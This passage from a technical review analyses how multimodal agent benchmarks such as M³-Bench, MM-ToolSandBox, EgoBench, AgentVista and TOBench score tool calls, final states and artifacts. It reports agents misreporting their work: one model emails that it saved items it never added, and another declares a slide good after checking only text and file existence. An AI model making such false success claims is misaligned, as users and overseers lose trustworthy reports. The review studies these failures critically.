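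A stricter rule would catch the wrong price. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, also pairs calls one to one, but it can require identical arguments or apply a rule the tester writes. Requiring identical arguments would also reject a harmlessly reworded search, so the tester would need different rules for prices and search terms.

### Scoring the order of the steps

Three further scores in M³-Bench measure how the agent arranged the calls that matched. In the café example, the reference solution puts both searches in the first step and the spreadsheet call in the second. Step coherence falls if the agent spreads the calls from one reference step over several steps of its own. Order consistency compares pairs of matched calls that belong to different steps in both solutions:

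order consistency = 1 − (pairs in reversed order) / (all such pairs)

An agent that searches for the ketchup, then the mustard, and then fills in the spreadsheet has perfect order consistency but loses some step coherence because it took three steps instead of two. As *AuditKIT* points out, running independent calls one after another can still be functionally correct, so a low step coherence score may only mean the agent was slow.

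Merge purity measures the opposite mistake, which is putting calls from different reference steps into one step:

merge purity = 1 − H(G | P) / log n

Here n is the number of reference steps with at least one match, and H(G | P) is the conditional entropy, the remaining uncertainty about a call's reference step once we know the agent's step. If the agent sends all three café calls at once, it tries to write the prices before it has them. With the similarities in the first row of the table above, the entropy is 0.637 and log 2 is 0.693, so merge purity drops to 0.08. Order consistency is then undefined, because no two calls fall in different steps of the agent's run.

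M³-Bench weights these three scores by each run's recall, so an agent can't score well by matching one easy call and leaving out the rest. An agent that matches half of the reference calls in perfect order therefore gets 0.5 for order consistency.

### Results for models from 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models, and GPT-5 had the highest average. The table shows its scores beside those of three other well-known models.

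| Model | Recall | Precision | Argument similarity | Order consistency | Task completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 0.583 | 0.290 | 0.671 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.433 | 0.249 | 0.520 | 0.423 |
| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.177 | 0.664 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.354 | 0.127 | 0.535 | 0.333 |

All 14 models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The scoring, however, would have the same weaknesses with any model.

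GPT-5's precision was low because it made so many calls. It averaged 14.8 per task, more than twice as many as the reference solutions, and about four of those matched a reference call. Even if it had matched every reference call, its precision would have been only about 0.44. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high count partly to frequent retries, but useful extra calls would also lower precision. In a published reference solution for a slide-making task, the last call saves the file, so an agent that then opened the finished deck to check it would get a lower score.

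The average combines seven scores, including one from model judges for how many of the reference steps the agent covered, but it leaves out task completion. Including task completion would put Grok 4 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.443 to 0.435. The average also counts recall several times, because recall weights the three step scores, and argument similarity closely follows recall.

Four model judges score task completion. The program drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other two. Each judge awards up to three points for planning, three for the process and four for the final result, so an agent could score 0.6 without producing a result. GPT-5's 0.671 therefore doesn't mean that it completed 67.1% of the tasks. The judges must also rely only on the agent's visible output, not on the reference, so a coherent answer about the wrong landmark might score well. Zhou and colleagues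 warn that judges tend to give too much credit to models trained like them, and the four judges here include GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which are also among the models tested.

The results for individual tasks are even less reliable, partly because each task has only about seven reference solutions on average. The tables for a museum task and a task about research stations give identical scores to three decimals for 12 of the 14 models, although the tasks need different tools, so one table may be a copy of the other. GPT-5's task-completion score is 0.640 both for cropping animals out of a photograph, where its recall was 0.958, and for finding research papers about animals, where its recall was 0.167. The judges' scores in these tables were therefore probably averages over groups of tasks.

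These problems make it hard to draw conclusions about vision from the task results. Zhou and colleagues write that Claude models lag on tasks that depend on vision, such as the shop-shelf task. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched no calls on that task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.400, the same as GPT-5 and slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.360.

Every model scores zero for order consistency on the shop-shelf task and on another about a tourist attraction, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 77.8% of the calls in the second. The most likely explanation is that all the reference calls in these tasks belong to one step, so the program has no pairs to compare and records a zero. Tasks like these account for some of the shortfall in GPT-5's overall score of 0.290, and the weighting by recall also lowers it, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 put most of its calls in the wrong order.

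### Why argument similarity follows recall

The argument similarity scores in the table can't come from the published formula alone. The formula averages only similarities of 0.8 or more, so any model with at least one such match should score at least 0.8, but the highest reported score is 0.583. Zhou and colleagues probably weighted this score by recall as well, although their paper describes the weighting only for the three step scores. Dividing each model's argument similarity by its recall gives between 0.84 and 0.96 for all 14 models, and 0.93 for GPT-5, which are plausible averages for strong matches.

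If so, the calls that matched were close to the reference for every model, and the low scores mainly reflect calls that didn't match. To the extent that the paper's conclusion about persistent gaps in "argument fidelity", one of its main conclusions, rests on this score, this weakens it. Wrong arguments could still be common, since a badly misread name can put a call below the 0.6 threshold, and the call then counts as missing. GPT-5 failed to match 37% of the reference calls. It may have skipped some, used a different tool, or sent the right tool the wrong argument, and recall doesn't distinguish between these cases.

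### Replaying the calls

Zhou and colleagues also reran each model's calls through the MCP software and sorted them by outcome. A call could fail because the software couldn't parse it, it named a tool that doesn't exist, or its arguments were invalid. A valid call could also fail because it asked for something the server couldn't find, such as a missing web page. The remaining calls succeeded and returned a normal result.

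The GPT-5, Grok and Gemini families had the highest shares of successful calls. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.5V, often invented tools or broke the required format. In one run, GLM-4.5V wrapped its request in extra markers, so no tool ran. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to read a film title from an image and repeatedly called a text-reading tool that didn't exist. Mistakes like these would probably also occur with typed input, so part of these models' low scores reflects weak tool use and has little to do with combining it with vision.

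A call can count as successful in this analysis even if the model misread the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received photographs of two landmarks and had to recommend the one with cleaner air. It placed the second landmark in Xining, China, but the landmark was in Tokyo. The map tool accepted the search and returned coordinates for downtown Xining, so the replay would not register the mistake. The model then called air-quality tools that didn't exist, which the replay would register. Without air-quality data, it relied on historical patterns, which suggested that Xining generally had cleaner air, but it recommended the first landmark, in Beijing, for its tourist infrastructure.

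Even with the full record of this run, the paper gives two conflicting explanations for the failed air-quality lookups. In a note beside the map search, it attributes them to the misidentified landmark. In its closing verdict, it calls the landmark recognition accurate and attributes them to the missing tools. The missing tools are the better explanation, because a call to a tool that doesn't exist fails for any city, but the landmark recognition was plainly wrong. Correcting only one of these mistakes would not have rescued the run. To measure how often misreading alone causes a failure, a tester could give the model the landmarks' names and rerun the task, as in the oracle substitution described earlier.

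### Valid solutions that differ from the reference

An agent can also lose credit without making a mistake. In one M³-Bench task, the user asks the agent to identify a fish from a photograph, choose a good fishing spot in New Jersey, check the weather there, plan a route from "the usual starting point" and find restaurants and a bait shop nearby. In the reference solution, the route runs from Newark to Sandy Hook. An agent that picked another good spot would send different locations to the weather, route and restaurant tools, so several of its calls might not match the reference. The agent would also have to guess the starting point, because the request doesn't mention Newark.

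The landmark task has a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly found the first landmark, in Beijing's Beihai Park, with a place-search tool. The task description calls for geocoding (turning an address or name into coordinates), which has its own tool. If the reference solution uses that tool, the correct search gets no credit, because the program only compares calls to the same tool.

Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by choosing servers whose functions overlap as little as possible. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which covers a much larger collection of 121 MCP servers, gives a rough idea of how often tools are interchangeable. It builds tasks from successful runs but grades the effects an agent produces, using a list of acceptable tools for each required action. Of 4,651 required actions, 15.5% accept at least two tools, and some accept up to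 twelve. If M³-Bench had a similar share, about one in six reference calls would have an equally good alternative that scores nothing.

Kamiński and colleagues' approach only partly removes the problem. They play back recorded tool results to give every model the same conditions, so a call that isn't in the recording returns an error even if it would have worked. When reviewers checked 750 results from one model, they agreed with the grader 74% of the time. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most disagreements were over runs that the grader failed and the reviewers would have passed.

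Other researchers compare tool calls with a reference less strictly. *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for radiology agents, ignores the order of calls, because a radiologist may reasonably check a scan's metadata before or after looking through the images. It subtracts 0.05 for each call that isn't in the reference, up to 0.30, so an agent can explore a little without losing most of its score. *CIPO* (2026) gives a model judge the reference as one possible solution and tells it to accept equivalent tools. *AuditKIT* allows several reference routes and scores the agent against the one that fits best. It describes the result as optimistic because the choice of route depends on what the agent did.

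Checking the final state works whichever route the agent takes, but it misses steps that leave no trace there, as with the unconfirmed return in τ-bench. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, therefore combines this check with a comparison of the agent's calls against a reference. Its reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, minus a penalty for long runs.

It may also be useful to check which tools an agent calls. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that agents fail partly because they stray from the tools that successful runs have in common. It defines these as the tools used in more than half of the successful runs on a task, across all the models tested. Low recall on M³-Bench may also signal a problem, but it is weaker evidence because M³-Bench compares each run with a single solution, which may include choices that most successful agents wouldn't make.

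*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which experts read the agents' runs and their judgments of success are compared with the benchmark's. Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare solutions and rate the similarity of calls, but not to judge whether the tested agents had done what the user asked. GPT-5 could therefore have averaged 0.482 while completing well over half of the tasks, or far fewer.

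## Checking the final state of tasks built on images: MM-ToolSandBox and EgoBench

M³-Bench shows which tool calls an agent made, but not whether the user ended up with what they asked for. τ-bench tests this for text tasks by checking the database after the conversation. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues at Apple extended the method to tasks that depend on images. Their benchmark, MM-ToolSandBox, builds on *ToolSandbox*, an earlier Apple benchmark without images. In *ToolSandbox*, tool calls change lasting records and a simulated user talks with the agent.

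MM-ToolSandBox has 258 scenarios and 1,284 images. The images come from the test sets of eight vision benchmarks and include everyday photographs, documents, charts and screenshots of professional software. Each scenario uses three to six images and two to five rounds of requests. The agent has 511 tools for 16 simulated applications, such as shopping, email, notes and shared expenses. Because describing every tool would overload a single prompt, the agent searches for tools by keyword as it needs them.

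GPT-5.4 plays the user, following a script. It can send images but can't see them, and it is instructed not to reveal what they contain. If the agent asks what a label says, the user tells it to look more carefully. In some scenarios, the user changes the goal halfway through or gives a wrong detail about an image, to see whether the agent notices. Depending on the script, the user sends all the images with the opening request, spreads them over the conversation, or holds them back until near the end.

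### From a screenshot to a saved note

In one scenario, the agent has to copy a part number from a crowded screenshot of Vivado, a chip-design program, into a note. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the project directory, looked up the note-taking tool and created the note. The part number was xcku3p-ffva676-1-e, but Opus wrote xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e. The notes application saved the wrong part number to its database and returned a success message. Opus never checked the note against the screenshot.

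MM-ToolSandBox scores a run like this in two ways. For the record match, a program compares the changes the agent made to the database with the changes the scenario calls for. It pairs the records using the Hungarian algorithm, as M³-Bench does for tool calls, and then compares them field by field. Identifiers and numbers must match exactly, while free text earns credit for the wording it shares with the expected text. The score for a pair of records is the average over its fields. The program then combines precision and recall, which here apply to database changes instead of tool calls:

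F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the agent alters a part of the database that the scenario doesn't mention, F1 drops to zero.

Suppose the expected note has a title and a ten-word body, and the agent gets only the part number wrong. The title scores 1.0 and the body about 0.9, so the note scores 0.95. If the scenario requires no other change, F1 is also 0.95, although the note is useless.

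The main measure is stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, reviews the conversation, tool results, database changes and images. It checks whether the agent performed the main action, followed every detail of the request, used the tools validly and avoided unwanted side effects, and whether the information is correct. The agent passes only if it meets all five criteria. Opus failed the part-number scenario because the information was wrong.

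The judge is instructed to ignore the agent's own claims of success. In another scenario, a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, correctly recognized diapers, a stacking toy and a toy bat in the user's photographs but never added them to the cart or the wish list. It then sent an email saying it had saved them. It failed all five questions.

The two measures often disagree. Of the scenarios in which each model had an F1 of at least 0.8, Opus 4.5 failed 48% on the strict measure and GPT-5.4 failed 52%. A final-state check that gives partial credit is therefore a poor measure of success when one misread value can spoil the result. τ-bench avoids this problem by requiring the final database to match the expected one exactly.

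### Checking that the scenarios are solvable

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, including the starting records and the expected changes, so some of them could have been impossible. To check, Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expected changes, the criteria for success and a list of the tools it would need. A scenario passed only if Opus then reached an F1 of at least 0.9 and satisfied the judge. Three annotators also reviewed 300 scenarios, corrected about 50 and removed 42.

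Opus received the answers, so its success shows that the tools are sufficient but not that the images are legible. The evidence for legibility comes from the annotators, who checked that each request referred unambiguously to what the images showed.

The check also works as a rough oracle substitution. Opus could complete these scenarios when its instructions included the answers but completed fewer than half without them, so operating the applications was not its main difficulty. But the instructions also named the right tools and the exact changes to make, so the difference reflects planning as well as reading. Ma and colleagues add that using Opus for this check may have favored Claude models.

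### Results

Ma and colleagues tested 12 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. They ran GPT-5.4 with different amounts of thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Strict success | Record match (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 0.847 |
| GPT-5.4, high thinking | 41.5% | 0.865 |
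| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5% | 0.817 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.7% | 0.817 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 29.1% | 0.794 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6% | 0.641 |

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by only two scenarios. GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher with thinking on the same images, so limits on what it could see do not fully explain its low score without thinking.

Success was about 20 points lower when the user sent all the images at the start than when they arrived over several turns. Ma and colleagues explain that the agent may need an early image again after dozens of tool calls, and they conclude that memory for several images is a major bottleneck. But they didn't run the same scenarios with different timing. Their software chose a timing that suited each group of images, so the scenarios may also have differed in other ways.

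Opus's pass rate also varied with the type of image. It passed 55.4% of scenarios with documents, charts or tables; 48.0% of those with text-heavy photographs; 37.2% of those with software screenshots; and 33.8% of those with photographs containing little text. Opus therefore did slightly worse with the last group than with screenshots, although Ma and colleagues call screenshots the hardest category for every model.

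They also adapted 50 scenarios so that the agent had to build interactive screens where the user could choose between options. Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did best with 26.0%, compared with 45.0% on the same tasks through text. GPT-5.4 passed only one of the 50. The agents often produced screens that didn't work and then spent many steps trying to fix them. This comparison uses the same tasks in both conditions, so it is better evidence than the comparison of image timing. It suggests that having to build a usable visual interface makes the tasks harder.

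### How accurate the judge is

Three experts independently marked 100 runs as passes or failures, and Ma and colleagues compared the majority verdict with the judge's. The judge agreed with the majority on 86 runs. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.71. The judge was stricter than the experts, passing 34 runs to their 44. It failed 12 of the runs they passed and passed 2 of the 56 they failed.

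The published success rates are therefore probably too low. When Ma and colleagues rescored every run with other judges, Opus 4.5 rose from 48.8% to 53.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and to 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. On the sample of 100 runs, the experts passed 44, Gemini 3 Flash passed 46 and Sonnet passed 34. The paper's statement that even the best model succeeds less than 50% of the time thus depends on the choice of judge. That choice barely affects the ranking of the models, and Opus came first with all three judges.

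### Whether misread images caused the failures

Ma and colleagues sorted the failed runs by which of the five questions the judge answered "no" to. They counted a factual error when the agent performed the main action but got the information wrong, and a task failure when it never performed the main action. The other failures were incomplete execution, where the agent missed part of the request, and unwanted actions.

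| Model | Failed runs | Factual errors | Task failures | Incomplete | Unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 70 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, high thinking | 151 | 76 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 151 | 74 | 51 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 167 | 85 | 53 | 12 | 17 |

Factual errors account for 53% of Opus's failures and about half of the other three models' failures. Ma and colleagues conclude that capable models struggle mainly with visual precision rather than with using tools.

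They found further support in the tools that agents discovered. Sonnet 4.5 found 86.9% of the tools in the reference solutions and called 80.6%. Opus 4.5 found 87.9% and called 81.0%, yet its success rate was 15 points higher. Finding the right tools therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Vision may not explain it either, because an agent can call the right tool with the wrong argument or at the wrong time for reasons unrelated to the image.

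An agent can also make a factual error without misreading an image. The judge checks the final information against the images, the tool results and the database, so an agent that reads every price correctly but adds them up wrongly can make a factual error. Among Opus's 70 factual errors, Ma and colleagues counted 29 misidentified objects and 16 misreadings of fine text. These 45 clear cases of misperception make up 34% of Opus's failures. But some task failures may also begin with a misreading. An agent that misreads the name on a bill may search for a contact who doesn't exist and give up.

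The experts who validated the judge marked only whether each run succeeded or failed, not the cause, so the 86% agreement is little evidence that the categories are accurate. Of the 66 sampled runs that the judge marked as failures, the experts marked 12 as successes. If the same proportion holds for the full benchmark, nearly a fifth of the failures that Ma and colleagues sorted may not have been failures.

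The harness may have caused more misreadings. Its instructions tell every agent not to reload images already attached to the conversation, and to read small text as best it can and proceed. Agents could still crop or enhance an image, but these instructions discourage a second look, which might have caught the wrong part number. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found fewer perception errors when agents could examine an image again.

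Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they based their conclusion about vision on sorting the judge's decisions, not on a controlled experiment, and they call for a comparison of scenarios with and without images. A later section covers experiments of this kind by other researchers.

### How failures change with model size

The Qwen 3.5 models differ in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Task failures made up 51% of all failures for the model with 4 billion parameters and 30% for the one with 27 billion, where factual errors made up 51%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a crossover, in which small models fail to work out what to do and larger ones fail to see accurately.

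These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so one category's share can grow just because another shrinks. As a share of all 258 scenarios, task failures fell from about 45% for the 4-billion model to about 20% for the 27-billion model and 12% for Opus 4.5. Factual errors fell from about 33% of scenarios for the 27-billion model to 27% for Opus, even though their share of failures rose slightly. Opus misread images less often than the 27-billion model, but the larger improvement was in planning.

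The definition of a factual error also leaves out some mistakes made by small models. A run counts as a factual error only if the agent performed the main action, so an agent that misreads a number but never saves the note isn't counted. The 4-billion-parameter model may therefore misread images at least as often as the larger ones.

Planning also explains most of the difference between some of the stronger models. Opus passed 19 more scenarios than Kimi 2.6. It had 20 fewer task failures but only 4 fewer factual errors, and it had 5 more incomplete runs. So perception could be the most common remaining problem for both models without being the main reason Opus outperforms Kimi.

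### EgoBench: first-person video and a strict database check

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on short first-person videos, such as those recorded by smart glasses. It was first released in May 2026 and has 1,590 tasks based on 68 videos, and 108 tools for shops, restaurants, kitchens, warehouses and homes.

In one task, a shopper is holding two bottles of wine. The agent has to recognize both and report their total price. It then has to look for wines under 150 yuan from the same country as the bottle with the gold cap. If there are any, the agent adds the cheapest to the cart, and otherwise it adds the two bottles the shopper is holding. Finally, it calculates the tax on the cart. The agent needs the video to tell which bottles the shopper means and the database to look up details such as the country of origin.

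Human annotators wrote a reference list of the tool calls needed for each task. An agent succeeds only if it makes all of these calls and leaves the database in the same state as the reference solution. The benchmark combines the approaches of M³-Bench and τ-bench, but its main score includes no partial credit.

Liu and colleagues ran the tasks with three kinds of dialogue. In the easy version, a simulated user gives one requirement at a time. In the hard version, the user is also impatient and adds irrelevant remarks. In the static version, the user gives the whole request at once, and the agent must complete it without further dialogue. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of eight models, with an average success rate of 34.95%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from ByteDance, came second with 22.2%.

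| Dialogue (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | All reference calls made | Correct final database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 40.9% | 36.2% |
| Hard | 40.8% | 30.9% | 27.0% |
| Static | 43.8% | 52.7% | 41.6% |

In 11% of tasks in the static version, Gemini left the database in the correct state without making all the reference calls. It may have found another valid route, reached the right result by luck, or skipped a step that doesn't change the database, such as the tax calculation. In 14% of tasks in the hard version, it made all the required calls but left the database in the wrong state, so checking only the calls would also have overstated its performance.

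The three versions use the same videos and underlying tasks, so harder images can't explain the large differences in success rates. Gemini succeeded in 27.0% of tasks with the difficult user and 41.6% in the static version, where it received the full request at once. Qwen3.6-Plus did worse in the static version, succeeding in 8.3% of tasks compared with 24.8% in the easy version. Liu and colleagues explain that a user who gives one requirement at a time does some of the agent's planning and can point out mistakes. Perception may still be a serious weakness, but planning and conversation also have large effects.

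Restaurant tasks were the hardest, with an average success rate of 9.1% across the eight models, compared with 22.9% for household tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to dense menus and similar-looking dishes, followed by complicated requirements about nutrition, allergies and taste. Differences between settings also depend on very few videos. The 175 kitchen tasks use only four videos, so one hard-to-see ingredient could affect many tasks.

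Liu and colleagues found that most failures came from misperception or faulty logic. Their program assigned each failed run one cause by checking, in order, for badly formed tool calls, perception errors, an incorrect user ID, missing reference calls and unwanted changes. It stopped at the first problem it found, so a run with errors in both perception and logic counted only as a perception error.

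The perception check is also indirect, so it can overcount or undercount perception errors. It tests whether the agent used the name of each relevant object in a lookup. If an agent recognizes the second wine but the conversation ends before it looks up the price, the program records a perception error. But an agent that can't tell which wine the shopper means can pass by looking up every bottle on the shelf. Extra lookups are common, as only 8.4% of Gemini's calls matched a reference call.

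### AgentVista: long searches that begin with an image

*AgentVista*, from February 2026, has 209 tasks based on real photographs, screenshots and diagrams. The agent can search the web, search for images, open web pages, and run code, for example to crop or enlarge an image. It has up to 30 turns. There is no database to change, so a judge checks only whether the agent's short final answer is correct.

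Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 27.3%, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at 24.4% each. The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They started with more than 300,000 images, favored tasks that depend on fine visual details and several tools, and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle unusually demanding requests, not how often they would fail in everyday use.

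One task shows a bookstore window with photographs of several authors. The agent has to find which of them had a book on the *New York Times* bestseller list for the most weeks in a given period. The correct answer was Donna Tartt, whose *The Goldfinch* spent 39 weeks on the list. Gemini 3 Pro cropped the photograph but didn't recognize Tartt. It then researched other authors and answered that Anthony Doerr's *All the Light We Cannot See* had spent about 84 weeks on the list. Each search could work perfectly without correcting the initial failure to recognize Tartt.

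The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash label the cause of each failure for four models. Visual misidentification was the most common label for all four, and invented or unsupported knowledge came second. But a failure with a single label can have more than one cause. In one run, the agent couldn't identify the logo on the floor of a university arena and found no match for it online. It then chose a university because the roof and running track looked similar. This counts as visual misidentification, although the agent could also have recognized that its evidence was too weak.

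Elsewhere, the paper calls long sequences of tool use and keeping track of constraints the main bottleneck, because nearly all models did better on tasks with several images than on tasks with one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 36.8% with several images and 23.7% with one. The paper attributes the difference to the extra views, which often reveal details missing from a single photograph. If that is right, the result is evidence that perception does limit the agents, because they succeed more often when they can see more. But the single-image and multi-image tasks also differ in content, so the comparison is not conclusive.

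The effect of tools differed between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.2% without tools, 20.1% with image processing alone, and 26.3% with search alone, which was almost its score with all the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.4% both without tools and with search alone, but 17.2% with image processing alone and 17.7% with all the tools. Sonnet seems to have benefited more from examining the picture closely than from searching online, although the difference between 13.4% and 17.2% is only eight tasks.

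Many failures also did not reflect a permanent limit on what a model could see. Gemini 3 Flash answered 21.1% of the tasks correctly on a single attempt, but 51.7% correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. When the model had to choose the best of its own 16 attempts, it scored 30.6%, so it often failed to recognize a correct answer it had produced.

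### How far the benchmarks agree

All three benchmarks find that misreading images commonly causes failure. MM-ToolSandBox and AgentVista rank it first, though AgentVista also calls long sequences of tool use the main bottleneck. EgoBench puts faulty logic alongside misperception. These rankings depend partly on the labeling rules. The effects of dialogue and thinking also show that better perception would not fix every failure.

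Even a clear finding that perception fails most often would not show that agents see worse when they also have to use tools. That would take a two-by-two comparison like the one described for the menu. A model could read most facts correctly and still fail often on these benchmarks, because each scenario usually requires several facts. If an agent reads each fact correctly 94% of the time and a scenario requires five, it will misread at least one in about 27% of scenarios, assuming the errors are independent. Opus 4.5 made factual errors in 27% of the MM-ToolSandBox scenarios, which could happen even if its vision is quite accurate and gets no worse when it uses tools.

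## Inspecting the finished artifact: TOBench and experiments on checking

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly score a changed database or a short answer, so the agent rarely has to look at a finished page. An agent making the café owner's spreadsheet does have to look, because correct prices can still show up as hash marks. *TOBench*, released in May 2026 (another version of the paper uses the name MM-ToolBench), tests agents on this kind of work. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent receives images, documents, audio or video and has to produce something such as a slide deck, an edited picture or a written report. Sixty-seven are customer-service tasks in areas such as travel, insurance and medicine, and the other 33 are creative tasks such as making advertisements or game graphics.

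TOBench has 324 tools on 27 MCP servers, although each task offers only the servers it needs and some common utilities. The tools include the more broadly useful ones from Toolathlon, others for slides, speech and video, and a custom tool that turns Word, Excel and PowerPoint files into images. A slide deck is stored as text, pictures and coordinates, so an agent needs a tool like this to see the slides as a person would. The agent can then work in a cycle of perceiving the input, acting, inspecting the rendered result and revising it.

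Each task has its own grading program, which people checked before use. The program uses ordinary code to test fixed requirements, such as file names and worksheet titles, and a model judge to assess qualities such as layout in the rendered product. Some criteria concern the agent's tool calls. Others concern facts that change over time, so the program may repeat a weather or map search to get the current answer. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

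The grade therefore depends mainly on the product. The criteria can include a required tool call, but the paper doesn't list an agent viewing its own work among them. An agent that got a layout right the first time could presumably pass without looking at it.

### A slide that the agent never viewed

In one task, a hotel manager is expecting a boy called Leo on his tenth birthday and wants a welcome slide for the television in his room. The agent has to turn a photograph of Leo into a picture of him as an astronaut on the moon, then put the picture, a title, a greeting and the hotel's logo on a slide that follows a template. The agent also has professional rules that the manager doesn't mention, which require it to review the template first, use 32-point type for the title and 24-point for the greeting, put the logo at the bottom, and check the finished layout.

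The agent first viewed the photograph and the logo, generated the astronaut picture, and opened the picture to make sure it matched the request. But it never viewed the template as a page. It only read a description of the file, from which it learned that the template had 11 layouts. The slide it created from the template already contained four objects, including a box with the placeholder text "Welcome Title". The agent added a new box with the title "Space Explorer" instead of filling that one. It then added the greeting, the picture and the logo, and saved the file.

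For its final check, the agent extracted the slide's text, requested a list of the objects on it, and confirmed that the file was in the folder. The extracted text still included "Welcome Title", so the agent could have found that mistake without seeing the slide. It concluded that the presentation looked good and ended the task.

*TOBench* reports that the slide had overlapping elements and formatting errors, and the coordinates in the record suggest how they arose. Assuming that the slide tool measures in inches, the new title started 0.5 inches from the top and the leftover box about 0.7 inches, so the two probably overlapped. The agent put the logo 7.5 inches down, which is the full height of a standard widescreen slide. If the template had that format, the logo was just below the visible area.

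### Scores

People completed 94% of the tasks, and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41%. The table shows how many tasks each of several models passed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All tasks (100) | Easy service (29) | Hard service (10) | Easy creation (10) | Hard creation (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41 | 19 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
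| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 32 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

No model passed more than 2 of the 13 hard creation tasks. The paper attributes this directly to missing visual checks, but the table casts doubt on that explanation. The models did about as badly on the hard service tasks, and Qwen3.5-Plus failed all ten. Several models also did better on easy creation tasks than on easy service tasks, although creative work should depend more on visual checks. The designers made tasks harder mainly by adding requirements, ambiguity and steps, which could lower scores even if every agent inspected its work.

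With 100 tasks, a score of 41% has a margin of error of about 10 points each way, so Qwen3.5-Plus's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. The margins are much wider for the smaller groups. Two passes in 13 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 4% to 42%.

Some rows of the published table also can't be based on the same 100 tasks. GPT-5's figures add up only if it attempted 97 tasks, and GPT-4o's only if it attempted 98. Claude Haiku 4.5's percentages for just three of the six groups would require at least 106 tasks, so its overall score of 27% is hard to interpret.

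The figure for people also warrants some caution, because the paper doesn't report how many took part or what software they used. Nor does it report how often the model judges agreed with people about layout and other visual criteria, and the whole task fails if a judge wrongly rejects one criterion.

### Where the failures come from

The designers sorted the failures by hand into five classes.

| Class | Example |
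|---|---|
| Tool call | Trying to read a PDF with a tool for plain text |
| Argument | Requesting a page beyond the end of a PDF |
| Multimodal ability | Misreading a field on an invoice |
| Missing self-check | Editing an image and declaring success without viewing it |
| Not the agent's fault | An outage at an outside service |

TOBench shows each model's error counts in a heatmap. Tool-call and argument errors were the most widespread. Stronger models made fewer of these basic errors, and their remaining errors were concentrated in multimodal reasoning and the final check. Weaker models made both kinds of errors. As with the Qwen models in MM-ToolSandBox, this shift doesn't mean that stronger models are worse at perception.

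A missing self-check also differs from the other classes because it doesn't create the fault. In Leo's case, the agent first misplaced the title and then failed to notice. The taxonomy lists overlapping slide elements under multimodal ability, so the mistake could also count there. Within the self-check class, the run fits both pseudo-verification, which means checking only things like the file's existence or metadata, and incomplete verification, because the agent inspected the astronaut picture but not the slide that contained it.

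In other runs, the agent inspected its work and still got the answer wrong. In one task, it had to turn a 46-second video tutorial into a written version with a screenshot for each of the tutorial's two parts. The agent viewed four frames from the video. It first said one frame showed a file called "data.csv", and later said the same frame showed "animals.csv". It then captured two screenshots, opened both and approved them. The agent failed the task because it hadn't matched the speech to the right moments in the video.

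Qwen3.5-Plus had a similar problem when it had to place two signatures on a lease. It kept adjusting their size and position from turn 5 to turn 40, but at the end the landlord's signature still covered the printed labels and the tenant's was far from its line. More revisions didn't help because the agent couldn't work out where the signatures should go.

A finished product can also look fine but be wrong. For a wedding budget, Gemini 3 Pro had to count the tables and chairs in a sketch, excluding a table the client had canceled. It counted 28 chairs instead of 27. The spreadsheet's formulas worked and the layout was tidy, but the total was $220 when it should have been $215.

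### Asking the agent to check, or adding a reviewer

*TOBench* gives examples of missing checks but doesn't test what would happen if agents checked more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They tested seven coding models with 17 changes to the harness, on coding tasks and on VisualBench, a new set of 18 visual tasks.

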